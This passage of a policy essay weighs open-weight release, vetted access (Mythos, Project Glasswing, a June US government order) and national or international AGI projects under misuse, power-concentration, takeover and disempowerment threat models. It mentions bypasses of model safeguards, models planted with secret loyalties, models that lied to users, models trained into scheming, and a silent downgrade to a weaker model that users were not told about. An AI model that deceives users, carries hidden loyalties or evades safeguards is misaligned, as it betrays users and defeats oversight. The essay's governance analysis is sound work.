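They also argue that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If most applications depend on a few models, one flaw exposes them all, as when worms spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A policy that depends on keeping weights secret fails all at once if someone steals them. It also draws attention away from defences that would work whoever had the model, and it means that only employees of a few companies can do safety research that requires deep access to the models.

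Defenders of restriction can reply that it doesn't have to last forever. If it takes two years to build up vaccine production or rewrite vulnerable software, delaying open models by two years is worthwhile even if they are eventually released. A government also doesn't have to watch every user, because a rule could apply only to the few companies that can train a model near the frontier and then give it away. This reply works well against the point about criminals and licences but badly against the point about international cooperation, since some of the most important of these companies are Chinese.

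The brittleness argument can also be used for or against open release. Thousands of companies may build on the same free model, which would create another monoculture. Attackers could search their own copies for weaknesses at leisure, and the developer couldn't make every user install a corrected version. Having many different models in use protects against a shared flaw, but open release increases that variety only if users don't all pick the same model.

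Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously support open models for now and prepare to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. That is reasonable for reversible policies, but changing course on open weights affects only future models. If there were a 10% chance that the next release would enable a catastrophe, being ready to change course afterwards would not reduce that risk.

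### Bargaining power and cheap labour

Open weights could slow gradual disempowerment. A small business that runs its own model doesn't hand its data to a supplier that might become a competitor, or face a sudden price rise from that supplier. A union, a local newspaper or a poor country can have an AI adviser that answers to them rather than to the company that gains from their decisions. The July letter makes a commercial version of this point, that open weights let organisations keep the value they create.

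Open weights could also speed up the process by making AI cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models might put welcome pressure on prices. Lower prices help companies that buy AI, but they hurt workers whose wages have to compete with it.

Owning a model doesn't give workers bargaining power, since their employer can download the same one. Bargaining power depends on being able to withhold something that others need, and workers can't withhold a file that is free to everyone. A household with its own AI might be better informed and harder to manipulate, but its labour could still be worth nothing. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, open weights help people steer institutions deliberately but may also let institutions run without people sooner.

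Whether open release does more to lower wages or to increase independence depends on how cheap AI would become anyway. If closed companies would soon cut their prices to similar levels, open release does little extra damage to wages, and the gain in independence outweighs it. AISI's figures don't show whether closed models would get that cheap, because they compare new open models with older closed ones, and a newer closed model might do the same work for less. Since several closed companies are competing, a large fall in price seems likely even without open weights. This suggests, with low confidence, that open release is mildly good under this threat model.

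### Tiered release

The harm varies so much between models that a single rule will be wrong for many of them. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding case by case. Developers would publish a model's weights only after a rigorous risk assessment gave credible evidence that they could manage the dangers. Less capable models would stay freely available, and riskier ones would go to a restricted group or remain closed. Amodei's mandatory tests could provide the evidence.

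Z.ai tried a voluntary version with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. The company also added systems to screen requests, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. It then released the weights under a permissive licence. A month later, Fasano and colleagues easily got past the safeguards. Two weeks may be enough to fix the worst flaws the partners found, but it is short compared with the months of head start that the lag already provides.

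A more useful test would examine the model with its safeguards removed, since somebody will remove them. It would also measure what the model adds to what attackers can already get, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. If a model finds software flaws that nobody has yet repaired, the developer could wait to release the weights until the repairs reach users. If it gives real help with pandemic weapons, the developer would have to wait until defences exist, which could take years.

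Testing has a drawback under the power-concentration threat model, because whoever runs the tests can decide who competes. A government could fail an AI model that threatens a favoured company, or one that its political opponents rely on. Publishing the criteria and using testers from several independent bodies would make this harder to hide.

Tests would also need to cover Chinese developers, because a rule that applied only to American ones would miss the strongest open models. By Raschka's figures, such a rule would cover Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, which is about six months behind the closed frontier, but not the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only three months behind. Amodei says that tests would have to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate on reducing the risk of biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too.

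## Should the most capable models be limited to vetted users?

A company that keeps its weights private still has to decide who may use the model. It can sell access to anyone, keep the model for its own staff, or admit only users that it or a government has vetted. Vetted access helps most against misuse, because it gives defenders time to prepare. If the main concern is concentration of power, vetted access is worse than releasing the model to everyone but better than limiting it to the company's staff. It probably has little effect on AI takeover or gradual disempowerment unless it restricts general abilities as well as dangerous ones.

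### The first users of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their flaws before attackers had a similar model.

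In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. Giving access to a few organisations can protect many people, because a flaw that Microsoft repairs in Windows is repaired for everyone who installs the update. But Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools, and only about 200 organisations had them. Vetting also didn't keep everyone else out. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement.

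A place on the list was valuable enough that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get one, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI ran a similar programme for its own models. In the spring, the White House rejected a plan to admit roughly 70 more companies, partly because officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic denied any shortage. Agencies such as the National Security Agency were already using the model, so the government was not a neutral judge of how many others should share the scarce access to it.

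### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that passed requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

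Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if the claim is right, the order kept almost nothing from attackers. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

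The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), a group of more than 100 companies and institutions. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 initially returned only to American organisations, and its successors remain limited to vetted organisations.

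The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely legal basis is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Outsiders can't confirm this or rule it out while the reasons stay secret.

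OpenAI faced a milder version when, at the administration's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent names and officials gave feedback. It also cites critics who objected that the system had no published criteria and no appeal. The administration lifted the limits in early July. These restrictions were in tension with an executive order signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order set up a voluntary framework under which the government may examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may help choose those partners. It expressly rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing.

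### The Stimson Center's objection

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that restricted access lets a few companies and agencies decide who may use AI and what answers they get. Fable 5's launch supports the point about answers. When a request looked like an attempt to train another model on Fable's outputs, the system passed it to a weaker model without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later, after researchers protested. Users could not easily have discovered the switch themselves, and a less scrupulous company might have kept it hidden.

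Stimson also argues that keeping attackers out diverts money and attention from patching software and hardening infrastructure. It notes that the administration proposed cutting the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by $700 million, but gives no evidence that access restrictions caused the proposed cut. In the Mythos case, restriction came with funding for defence. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced another $35 million in credits. Credits for a company's own product cost it less than cash, but defenders can still use them.

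Stimson makes a stronger case about timing. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but argues that open models and foreign rivals will soon end the defenders' head start. Stimson and Anthropic agree that the bottleneck until then is patching flaws rather than finding them.

### One holder, several or everyone

Forethought compares four options for who can use a dangerous capability: no one, one actor, several trusted actors, or everyone. Wide access raises the risk of proliferation, in which terrorists or foreign adversaries obtain the capability. Giving access to only one actor creates a very high risk of a coup, and Forethought strongly advises against it.

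A single holder is the worst case for coups because nobody else can match or check what the holder does, whether that is hacking into military systems or planting secret loyalties. Even a few more holders reduce this risk. In the earlier invented example, going from one holder to ten cuts the chance of a power grab from 10% to 1%. If each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the model, that step adds only about 0.9 percentage points of misuse risk, but going from ten to a hundred raises the total risk of a power grab or misuse almost fivefold. On these numbers, a small group of holders is much safer than either a single holder or a large group.

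The calculation assumes that the holders are independent, but users of a hosted model may not be. In June, one letter led Anthropic to cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company chief or president planning a coup could start by cutting off the other trusted actors, leaving only one with access just when the others were needed. Vetted access therefore protects against a coup only if no single person can withdraw it from everyone. Access to models from several companies would help, as would copies that a legislature or an auditor ran on its own machines.

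A company could give no one access by training its model to refuse all work on new weapons, whoever asks. But someone inside the company may be able to remove that training or use a version that never had it. Two models with different safeguards can share the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do. An insider who gets around the refusals has sole access, which is the worst of the four arrangements. In the invented example, the total risk is about 10% with one holder and 1% to 2% with ten. Giving no one access is therefore safer than having ten holders only if insiders have less than roughly a 10% to 20% chance of defeating the safeguards.

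Forethought suggests several ways to lower that chance. A company could avoid training a version without safeguards, or require several people to approve its use and log everything it does. It could divide development among teams so that no one controls every stage. It could also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so that later tampering could be detected. These measures have to work even against the most senior executives. Forethought leaves one large gap open, because technical staff routinely retrain models during research, and any retraining could produce a version that ignores the rules.

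### Sharing by capability

How many people and institutions should have access to a model depends on what it can do. Forethought would keep military capabilities from the public but have several government bodies oversee their development and use. For hacking, it recommends starting with the people who secure critical systems, especially in AI companies and the armed forces, and giving access to others later. Several parties should monitor this defensive work, because someone paid to find flaws could exploit them instead of reporting them. Glasswing followed much the same order a year after Forethought published its advice.

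Employees and auditors should have access to AI that is good at AI research, because without it they could miss a sophisticated secret loyalty. Someone who fears a fast takeoff has a separate reason to give it to no one else, since wider access would let more groups start a loop of self-improvement. But Forethought usually favors wide access to AI that gives strategic advice, because many people benefit from good planning and a would-be ruler gains most from being the only one with such advice. If public release would cause serious misuse, Forethought still favors access for company staff, board members, auditors, foreign governments and representatives of all political parties.

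These categories are hard to separate because one general model may have all four abilities. A company can block requests about hacking and still answer questions about election strategy if its classifiers can tell them apart. The June dispute was about this kind of boundary, between finding flaws to repair them and finding flaws to exploit them.

### The sign under each threat model

Under the misuse model, limiting a model with dangerous abilities to vetted users is better than releasing it to everyone, provided that the vetted group includes the people who can build defences. The benefit is probably larger and longer-lasting in biology than in hacking, because fewer legitimate users need the dangerous abilities and defences take longer to build. In hacking, the restriction could do more harm than good once attackers have comparable open models, because it would then mainly hold back defenders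 who failed the vetting.

Glasswing reduced the danger of power concentration if Anthropic would otherwise have kept Mythos for its own staff, because it gave some 50 outside organisations access to a strong model, but it increased the danger if Anthropic would otherwise have released the model to everyone. The first alternative seems more realistic for April, because Anthropic did not think its safeguards were ready for general release. By June it had released Fable 5 to the public, so the government's order clearly increased the danger of power concentration.

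Vetting outside users does little to prevent AI takeover, because it leaves the developer free to use the model in its own research. It helps slightly by limiting how many people run the strongest systems, and by letting the developer withdraw a model that misbehaves. It would do net harm if it shut out independent safety researchers. Including them among the first vetted users avoids most of that harm.

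For gradual disempowerment, the effect depends largely on how broad the restriction is. Blocking only hacking and biology changes little, because companies can still automate ordinary work. Restricting general ability would delay some job losses, but it would also give approved firms cheap AI labour that their competitors could not buy. The delay would end when access widened, but those firms might keep the market share they had gained. Other countries would also depend on American permission, which Stimson thinks could push them towards Chinese models. A broad restriction is therefore probably mildly harmful under this threat model, though none of these effects has been measured.

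### Who vets, who sees the logs and who can object

A company that vets users can keep out competitors, as can a government that tests open models. If the government does the vetting and the same office commands the army, vetting gives that office more of the power it would need for a coup. Under the misuse model, it matters little whether the company or the government vets users, as long as it checks applicants well.

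Anthropic's current rules mix the two. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. Individuals such as open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest. The middle tier is for professional teams that test defences by attacking them. The highest covers tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application for it with the US government. The company can withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

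Adding a second vetter can help or harm, depending on its powers. Suppose two vetters judge independently, and each mistakenly admits 10% of dangerous applicants and refuses 10% of legitimate ones.

| Rule | Dangerous applicants admitted | Legitimate applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One vetter decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Either can approve | 19% | 1% |

If two parties vet users, someone who fears misuse should want access to require both approvals, so that either party can block a dangerous applicant. Someone who fears a power grab should want one approval to be enough, so that neither party can shut out a rival alone. The rule can depend on the capability. Requiring both approvals makes sense for weapons design, where few people have a legitimate need, while requiring only one makes sense for strategic advice, where the main danger is exclusion.

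Logging what users ask creates a similar conflict. Anthropic normally requires users in its programme to let it retain their data, though some organisations are exempt. This helps it catch a vetted user who turns to crime, and Forethought points out that some misuse can be seen only across many sessions. But a company that can read what political parties, journalists and rival firms ask its model also gains power over them. Logging the company's own staff is less dangerous in this way and does more to prevent a coup, especially if outside auditors can read the logs. Logging should therefore be strictest for insiders who use models without safeguards, and lightest for members of the public who ask for ordinary advice.

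Emergencies need their own rule, because waiting for two bodies to agree could let an attack continue. A government could be allowed to suspend access at once, provided a court or independent technical body confirmed the decision within days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Under this emergency rule, officials in June would have had to show their evidence to someone outside the dispute, who could have asked straight away whether weaker models did the same thing.

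## Would one national AI project be safer than several companies?

A national project would replace the competing American companies with a single effort under government direction, so the government would decide who may build a powerful model as well as who may use one. This would almost certainly make a seizure of power easier. It would probably reduce misuse by making it harder for criminals and weaker states to steal a dangerous model. Its effect on the risk of AI takeover is unclear, because that depends on how China responds and who runs the project. Under gradual disempowerment, the main danger is that the government would come to depend on its own AI instead of its citizens' work.

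### Who wants one

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted the United States to win the race to AGI, which here means AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task.

By 2026 others wanted public control for different reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in the major AI companies, and CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes President Trump saying in June that he and Sanders were not far apart on some economic views. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned other technology leaders that the people who wanted to nationalise their companies had momentum. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic,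 the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposed turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors gave up on them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every technological revolution brings such calls.

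Public ownership differs from a single project, since a government that owned half of five companies would still have five projects. The most detailed analysis of a single project is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They call development centralised when only one Western project does pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. By "Western" they mostly mean American. A government could centralise development by merging the existing developers or shutting down all but the leader.

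### Racing between Western developers

Merging rival developers removes their reason to skimp on safety, so Davidson and Hadshar are fairly confident that one project would mean less racing within the West. They are much less sure the reduction would be large. Teams inside the project could still compete, and a government could instead restrain several companies by regulation. Competition also has some benefits, because companies examine each other's systems for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

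A commenter on the analysis doubted that last point, having seen no race to the top on safety in the previous year. The discussion resumed after several companies released models that blatantly lied to users, and many customers switched to them anyway because they were more capable. One author then agreed that consumer pressure looked weaker than before and said that other conversations had made them more worried about racing. They still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

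Events in September 2026 tested whether rivals could slow down without merging. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on a single Saturday. OpenAI then revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Amodei asked the US government to mediate this cooperation or at least enable it. The companies worried that antitrust law might forbid the cooperation, which made many people suspect their motives.

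A company gives up little by making an endorsement. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and opposition from Trump stand in the way. In September, rivals showed that they could agree on the problem, but not that any of them would accept a loss to solve it. The government could let them coordinate on safety without merging them, which would provide some of the promised benefits of a single project. If it refuses even that, well-regulated companies are not a realistic alternative, and the case for a single project becomes stronger than Davidson and Hadshar assumed.

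### Racing with China

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Davidson and Hadshar reason that a country races less when it is further ahead, because it can slow down without losing first place. If one project pooled all American chips, it might progress faster and widen the lead, which could reduce racing later. The United States could then use that lead to pause at the most dangerous point, between AI that matches people and AI far beyond them.

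Suppose for illustration that American developers are 24 months away from AI that matches people and China is 30 months away, so the American lead is six months. If merging the companies into one national project brings the American date forward to 18 months and China's stays where it is, the lead doubles to a year, and the project can pause for most of that year and still be first. If China responds with its own national project and gets there in 24 months, the lead is six months again, but both countries have six fewer months for safety research. If China gets there in 21 months, the lead falls to three.

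China may well respond to an American national project, since Chinese leaders would see it as a sign that Washington regards AGI as decisive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also predicts that such a project would alarm other nations. Davidson and Hadshar mention that China might try to slow the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips.

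The merger might not speed up American work. A single organisation has more bureaucracy and tries fewer ideas, and one commenter argued that thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and research priorities can matter more than the amount of compute. Another blamed centralisation for slow progress in nuclear fusion, where one faction won the government's money for ever larger reactors of one design, the tokamak, and other designs were underfunded. Other commenters replied that fusion was held back by the need for better magnets and electronics. The example is weak evidence either way, because we can't know how fusion would have progressed with several well-funded programmes.

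A longer lead helps only if the government uses it to pause. Pausing could be politically difficult for a project that Congress funded to beat China. Davidson and Hadshar also note that the argument assumes that leaders act rationally and know how large their lead is. If American officials wrongly believe that China is close behind, they will race anyway. The real lead looks short, about three months over the best Chinese open model by Raschka's figures. A pause as long as many safety researchers would want could use up all of it.

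Some people who fear takeover hope that a national project would be slow. One commenter expected centralisation to slow progress massively and saw this as the most important consideration. One of the authors accepted that view as reasonable, but preferred competent, targeted safety work to indiscriminate delay. Bureaucracy therefore counts in favour of the project for someone who wants more time, but against it for someone who wants a bigger lead over China, unless China slows down too.

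### Theft of the weights

A single project would give intruders fewer systems to attack, and it could draw on the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, and China might start trying to break in earlier, before the defences were ready. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is unclear whether theft would be more or less likely overall, given these opposing effects.

A commenter argued for one project with simple arithmetic. If one project has a 50% chance of losing its weights and three projects each have an independent 33% chance, the chance that at least one of the three loses them is about 70%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of projects, and its last column shows how secure each project would have to be to match the single one.

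| Number of projects | Chance of at least one theft if each has a 1 in 3 chance | Chance per project that would match one project at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 29% |
| 3 | 70% | 21% |
| 5 | 87% | 13% |

For several projects to be as secure together as a single project, each must be much more secure than that one. But the calculation leaves out the extra effort attackers would put into a single project. If that effort raised the chance of theft from 50% to 70%, the single project would lose its advantage over three. The companies' security failures may also not be independent, since one flaw in widely used software could expose all of them at once. Three targets would then add less risk than the table suggests.

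One author answered that the projects need only be secure enough for the threat they face, and expected that the US government could give two to five of them protection near the top of a standard five-level scale. The author also warned that a merger might not reduce the number of people who could leak or spy. Three laboratories with 100 employees each have 300 such people, while a national effort to beat China might hire 1,000.

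Another commenter thought the comparison should be between equally capable models. These would be equally worth stealing whoever built them, so better security should mean fewer thefts. The author replied that starting a national project would itself make China more eager to steal the technology, because it would show how much the United States valued it.

Both arguments could be right, each about a different kind of thief. China has the skill and motive to keep attacking a well-defended project, whereas a criminal group or a poorer state may fail. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think centralisation is more likely to reduce proliferation than to keep the weights from China. This makes centralisation mildly good under the misuse model, especially for biology, where a single leak could do great harm. But the benefit would last only until Chinese developers published models of similar strength,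 which an American merger would not prevent.

### Power concentration

Davidson and Hadshar are confident that a single project would concentrate power more. It would control more resources than any one company does now, and no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to share its best models. A commenter objected that a monopolist would still want to sell access at high prices. One of the authors replied that the project could sell weaker models at a large mark-up and keep the strongest for itself.

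The project would also be closer to the government. A president can't supervise five companies as closely as one project, so each of the five keeps some independence. With a single project, nearly the same people would control the strongest AI and command the army.

A single national project would make two of Forethought's risk factors for a coup, secret loyalties and exclusive access, harder to guard against. When several developers are about equally capable, each can examine the others' models, and a government can use one company's AI to monitor another's. Forethought points out that a lone project would know far more than anyone else about hiding and detecting loyalties. It would also audit its models with its own AI, which might share the loyalty it was meant to detect. Every ministry and military unit would depend on the same supplier, so one hidden flaw would affect them all.

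How much a merger would concentrate power depends on what would happen without it. It would add less concentration if automated research were going to put one company far ahead of the rest anyway. Davidson and Hadshar also say that a slow national project might leave power more evenly divided between the United States and China, if separate American companies would otherwise have given the United States a large enough lead to dominate the world. They give this exception little weight because it requires several uncertain things to happen together.

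### Their verdict and the strongest replies

Davidson and Hadshar think it is very unclear whether a single project would do good or harm. Their best guess is that it would do harm, because it would greatly increase the concentration of power and, in their view, bring only small benefits. They expect China to speed up, regulation to restrain Western companies reasonably well, and the government to be able to protect several developers. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and say that a higher probability of takeover or of world-ending weapons could change their answer.

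An example with invented numbers shows how much that estimate matters. Suppose a national project cuts the takeover risk by a fifth but adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, the project cuts it by only 2 points, less than the 3 it adds to the dictatorship risk. If the takeover risk starts at 40%, the project cuts it by 8 points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the project is safer only when the takeover risk starts above 15%. How to weight the outcomes is a separate dispute, and one of the authors thinks it isn't obvious that a human dictatorship would be better than an AI one.

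People most worried about AI takeover have an argument for a single project that doesn't depend on racing. A commenter adapted it from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. Each additional project means another draw, and a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them. An aligned system built three months earlier might not help much. The commenter wants one careful project to build as few systems as possible, inspect each one, and use any aligned system to make later ones safer.

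The authors replied that one good project might make the rest safer. It could find a way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads models to scheme, which would make every developer more careful. The commenter gave a shared solution a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk but the evidence only a 30% chance, and doubted that companies would hand over valuable secrets. One author thought that, for now and the next few years, a good project helps more than a bad one harms, but that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons capable of ending the world.

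Suppose each project independently has a 20% chance of producing a misaligned AGI. Going from one project to three raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 49% if a single failure is enough to cause it, but cuts the risk to 0.8% if a single success is enough to prevent it. The best number of projects therefore depends on whether attack or defence is easier, even when the failure rate is the same. But if all the developers use the same flawed training method, they will fail together, and the risk stays near 20% however many there are.

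A single project is also easier to stop. Its managers could investigate a worrying test result without fearing that a domestic rival would overtake them, and a government that wanted a halt would need to persuade only one organisation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that such a project could switch to designing the technology for enforcing a halt elsewhere.

But the ability to stop is useful only if the people in charge want to use it. One commenter who feared takeover opposed a US project in the near term for this reason, predicting that the incoming Trump administration would appoint someone who ignored the danger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which takes no side on whether to merge, similarly warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. The leaders of several companies are unlikely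 to be equally reckless. A merger replaces them with one leadership, which could be better or worse than all of them. Someone who fears takeover therefore has good reason to support a project under cautious leaders and oppose one under reckless leaders, but may not know which kind of project Congress is founding.

### Designs meant to change the sign

Davidson and Hadshar disagree with people who think rising training costs and governments' desire for control make a merger inevitable. They argue that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both still profit, and that governments can get what they need through contracts, as they do with private arms manufacturers. But Davidson and Hadshar agree with a commenter that designing a good version of either one project or several is more useful than arguing over which is better. A president might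 decide alone whether to merge the companies but would leave the details to officials who are easier to advise.

The proposed designs try to keep the benefits of a single developer while limiting its power:

- **Market access.** Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, so that the public gets good AI at competitive prices.
- **Limited rights.** The law could forbid the project to lobby, advertise or invest in the media, and restrict how it makes money.
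- **Divided oversight.** Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments would supervise it, and no one person inside it could take major decisions alone.

Forethought also prefers a partnership with private companies to outright nationalisation, because it leaves some staff and assets outside the government's direct control.

The most specific design confines the project to pre-training. Under this proposal, from the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's piece, only the project could increase the effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms) used in pre-training. It would test each model for catastrophic risks and then pass it to more than five companies, which would do the later training, build products and compete for customers. There would be no race within the West to train the largest model, and the project would have no customers of its own and would not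 set prices.

The boundary has a gap because the project would also train AI to do AI research for its own use. That ability could start a fast takeoff or be used to hide a loyalty in the next model, and any loyalty that survived the later training would end up in every company's products. The companies might also start a new race in the later stages if those stages add enough ability. The design probably reduces ordinary monopoly power a good deal. It does less to prevent a coup by insiders, unless outside auditors can inspect the research systems with tools as good as the project's own.

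### Could the project ignore its own checks?

Davidson and Hadshar say they have seen no plan that seems nearly strong enough to stop a project from ignoring these checks once it had enormous power. A company has to offer good products to survive against its competitors, whereas a national project would share its models only because a rule required it to, and the government that wrote the rule could repeal it.

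Some checks on a national project work only while it still accepts the authority of other institutions. A ban on lobbying works only if someone notices a breach and the project obeys the court. A committee needs accurate information, most of which the project would supply. Market access is little better if the companies run the models on the project's servers, since one order could cut them all off, as happened to users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

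A check on a national project is stronger when outsiders hold something the project can't easily take back. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that any developer that gets far ahead should have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If this rule applied to a national project, outsiders would have a fairly strong model on their own machines. But thieves could steal the weights from any buyer, so the rule would give up some of the security that was a reason for merging.

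Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects them to help, because one person can't remove them all alone and a leader may never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. This reply is fair for the early years, when the project still needs engineers, funding and chips from people who could refuse, but it becomes weaker as AI replaces those people. A project's founding rules therefore can't make it safe on their own, though some designs may still help.

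### An international project

Other governments could provide some of those outside checks. Forethought published research notes on this idea in January 2026, though *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes them as work in progress that Forethought doesn't plan to pursue further. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that if a company is about to become overwhelmingly powerful, its government can monitor it and take control by force, but no higher authority can do the same to a government's own project. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but joining a shared project would give them a say from the start, and they could resist if one member turned authoritarian.

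The model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim rules, which member countries replaced with a definitive agreement in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The AGI version would be founded by the Five Eyes countries and four countries important to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares this version with three alternatives.

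| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages of the international project |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; may have a longer lead through pooled resources | More bureaucracy; more places from which secrets could leak |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing; probably better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
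| A UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; no Security Council deadlock | Less legitimate; less likely to include China, which could mean racing or conflict |

An international project looks better than a US-only one if the main threat is power concentration, and possibly if it is fast takeoff, but somewhat worse for secrecy. Compared with regulated companies, it raises the same dispute as a national project, because a coalition is still a monopoly. A UN-led project would do the most to end the race with China, a race no national government can regulate. One author of the 2024 analysis thought the case for merging American and Chinese work was stronger than the case for merging American companies, but that the two countries were very unlikely to agree to it.

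Under the voting rules, the other founders could together block major decisions, but not everyday ones. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that cooperate would receive 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes follow shares, so the United States could settle everyday questions alone. A major decision, such as deploying a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

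The founders' consent matters more than the two-thirds vote, because the allies might have no veto if only the vote were required. Companies may buy shares but can't vote, so if they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, just over two thirds. Yet the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only the two-thirds vote for major decisions.

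The proposal adds physical checks in case the United States breaks the agreement. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, and leaders of every founding member would have switches to shut down the project's data centres. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, so that two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt the model. These checks are much stronger than a promise, but someone has to decrypt a model to run it, and a government that seized a data centre at that moment might get a working copy. The switches would then have to work before soldiers or engineers could disable them. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse these checks, and suggests a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own.

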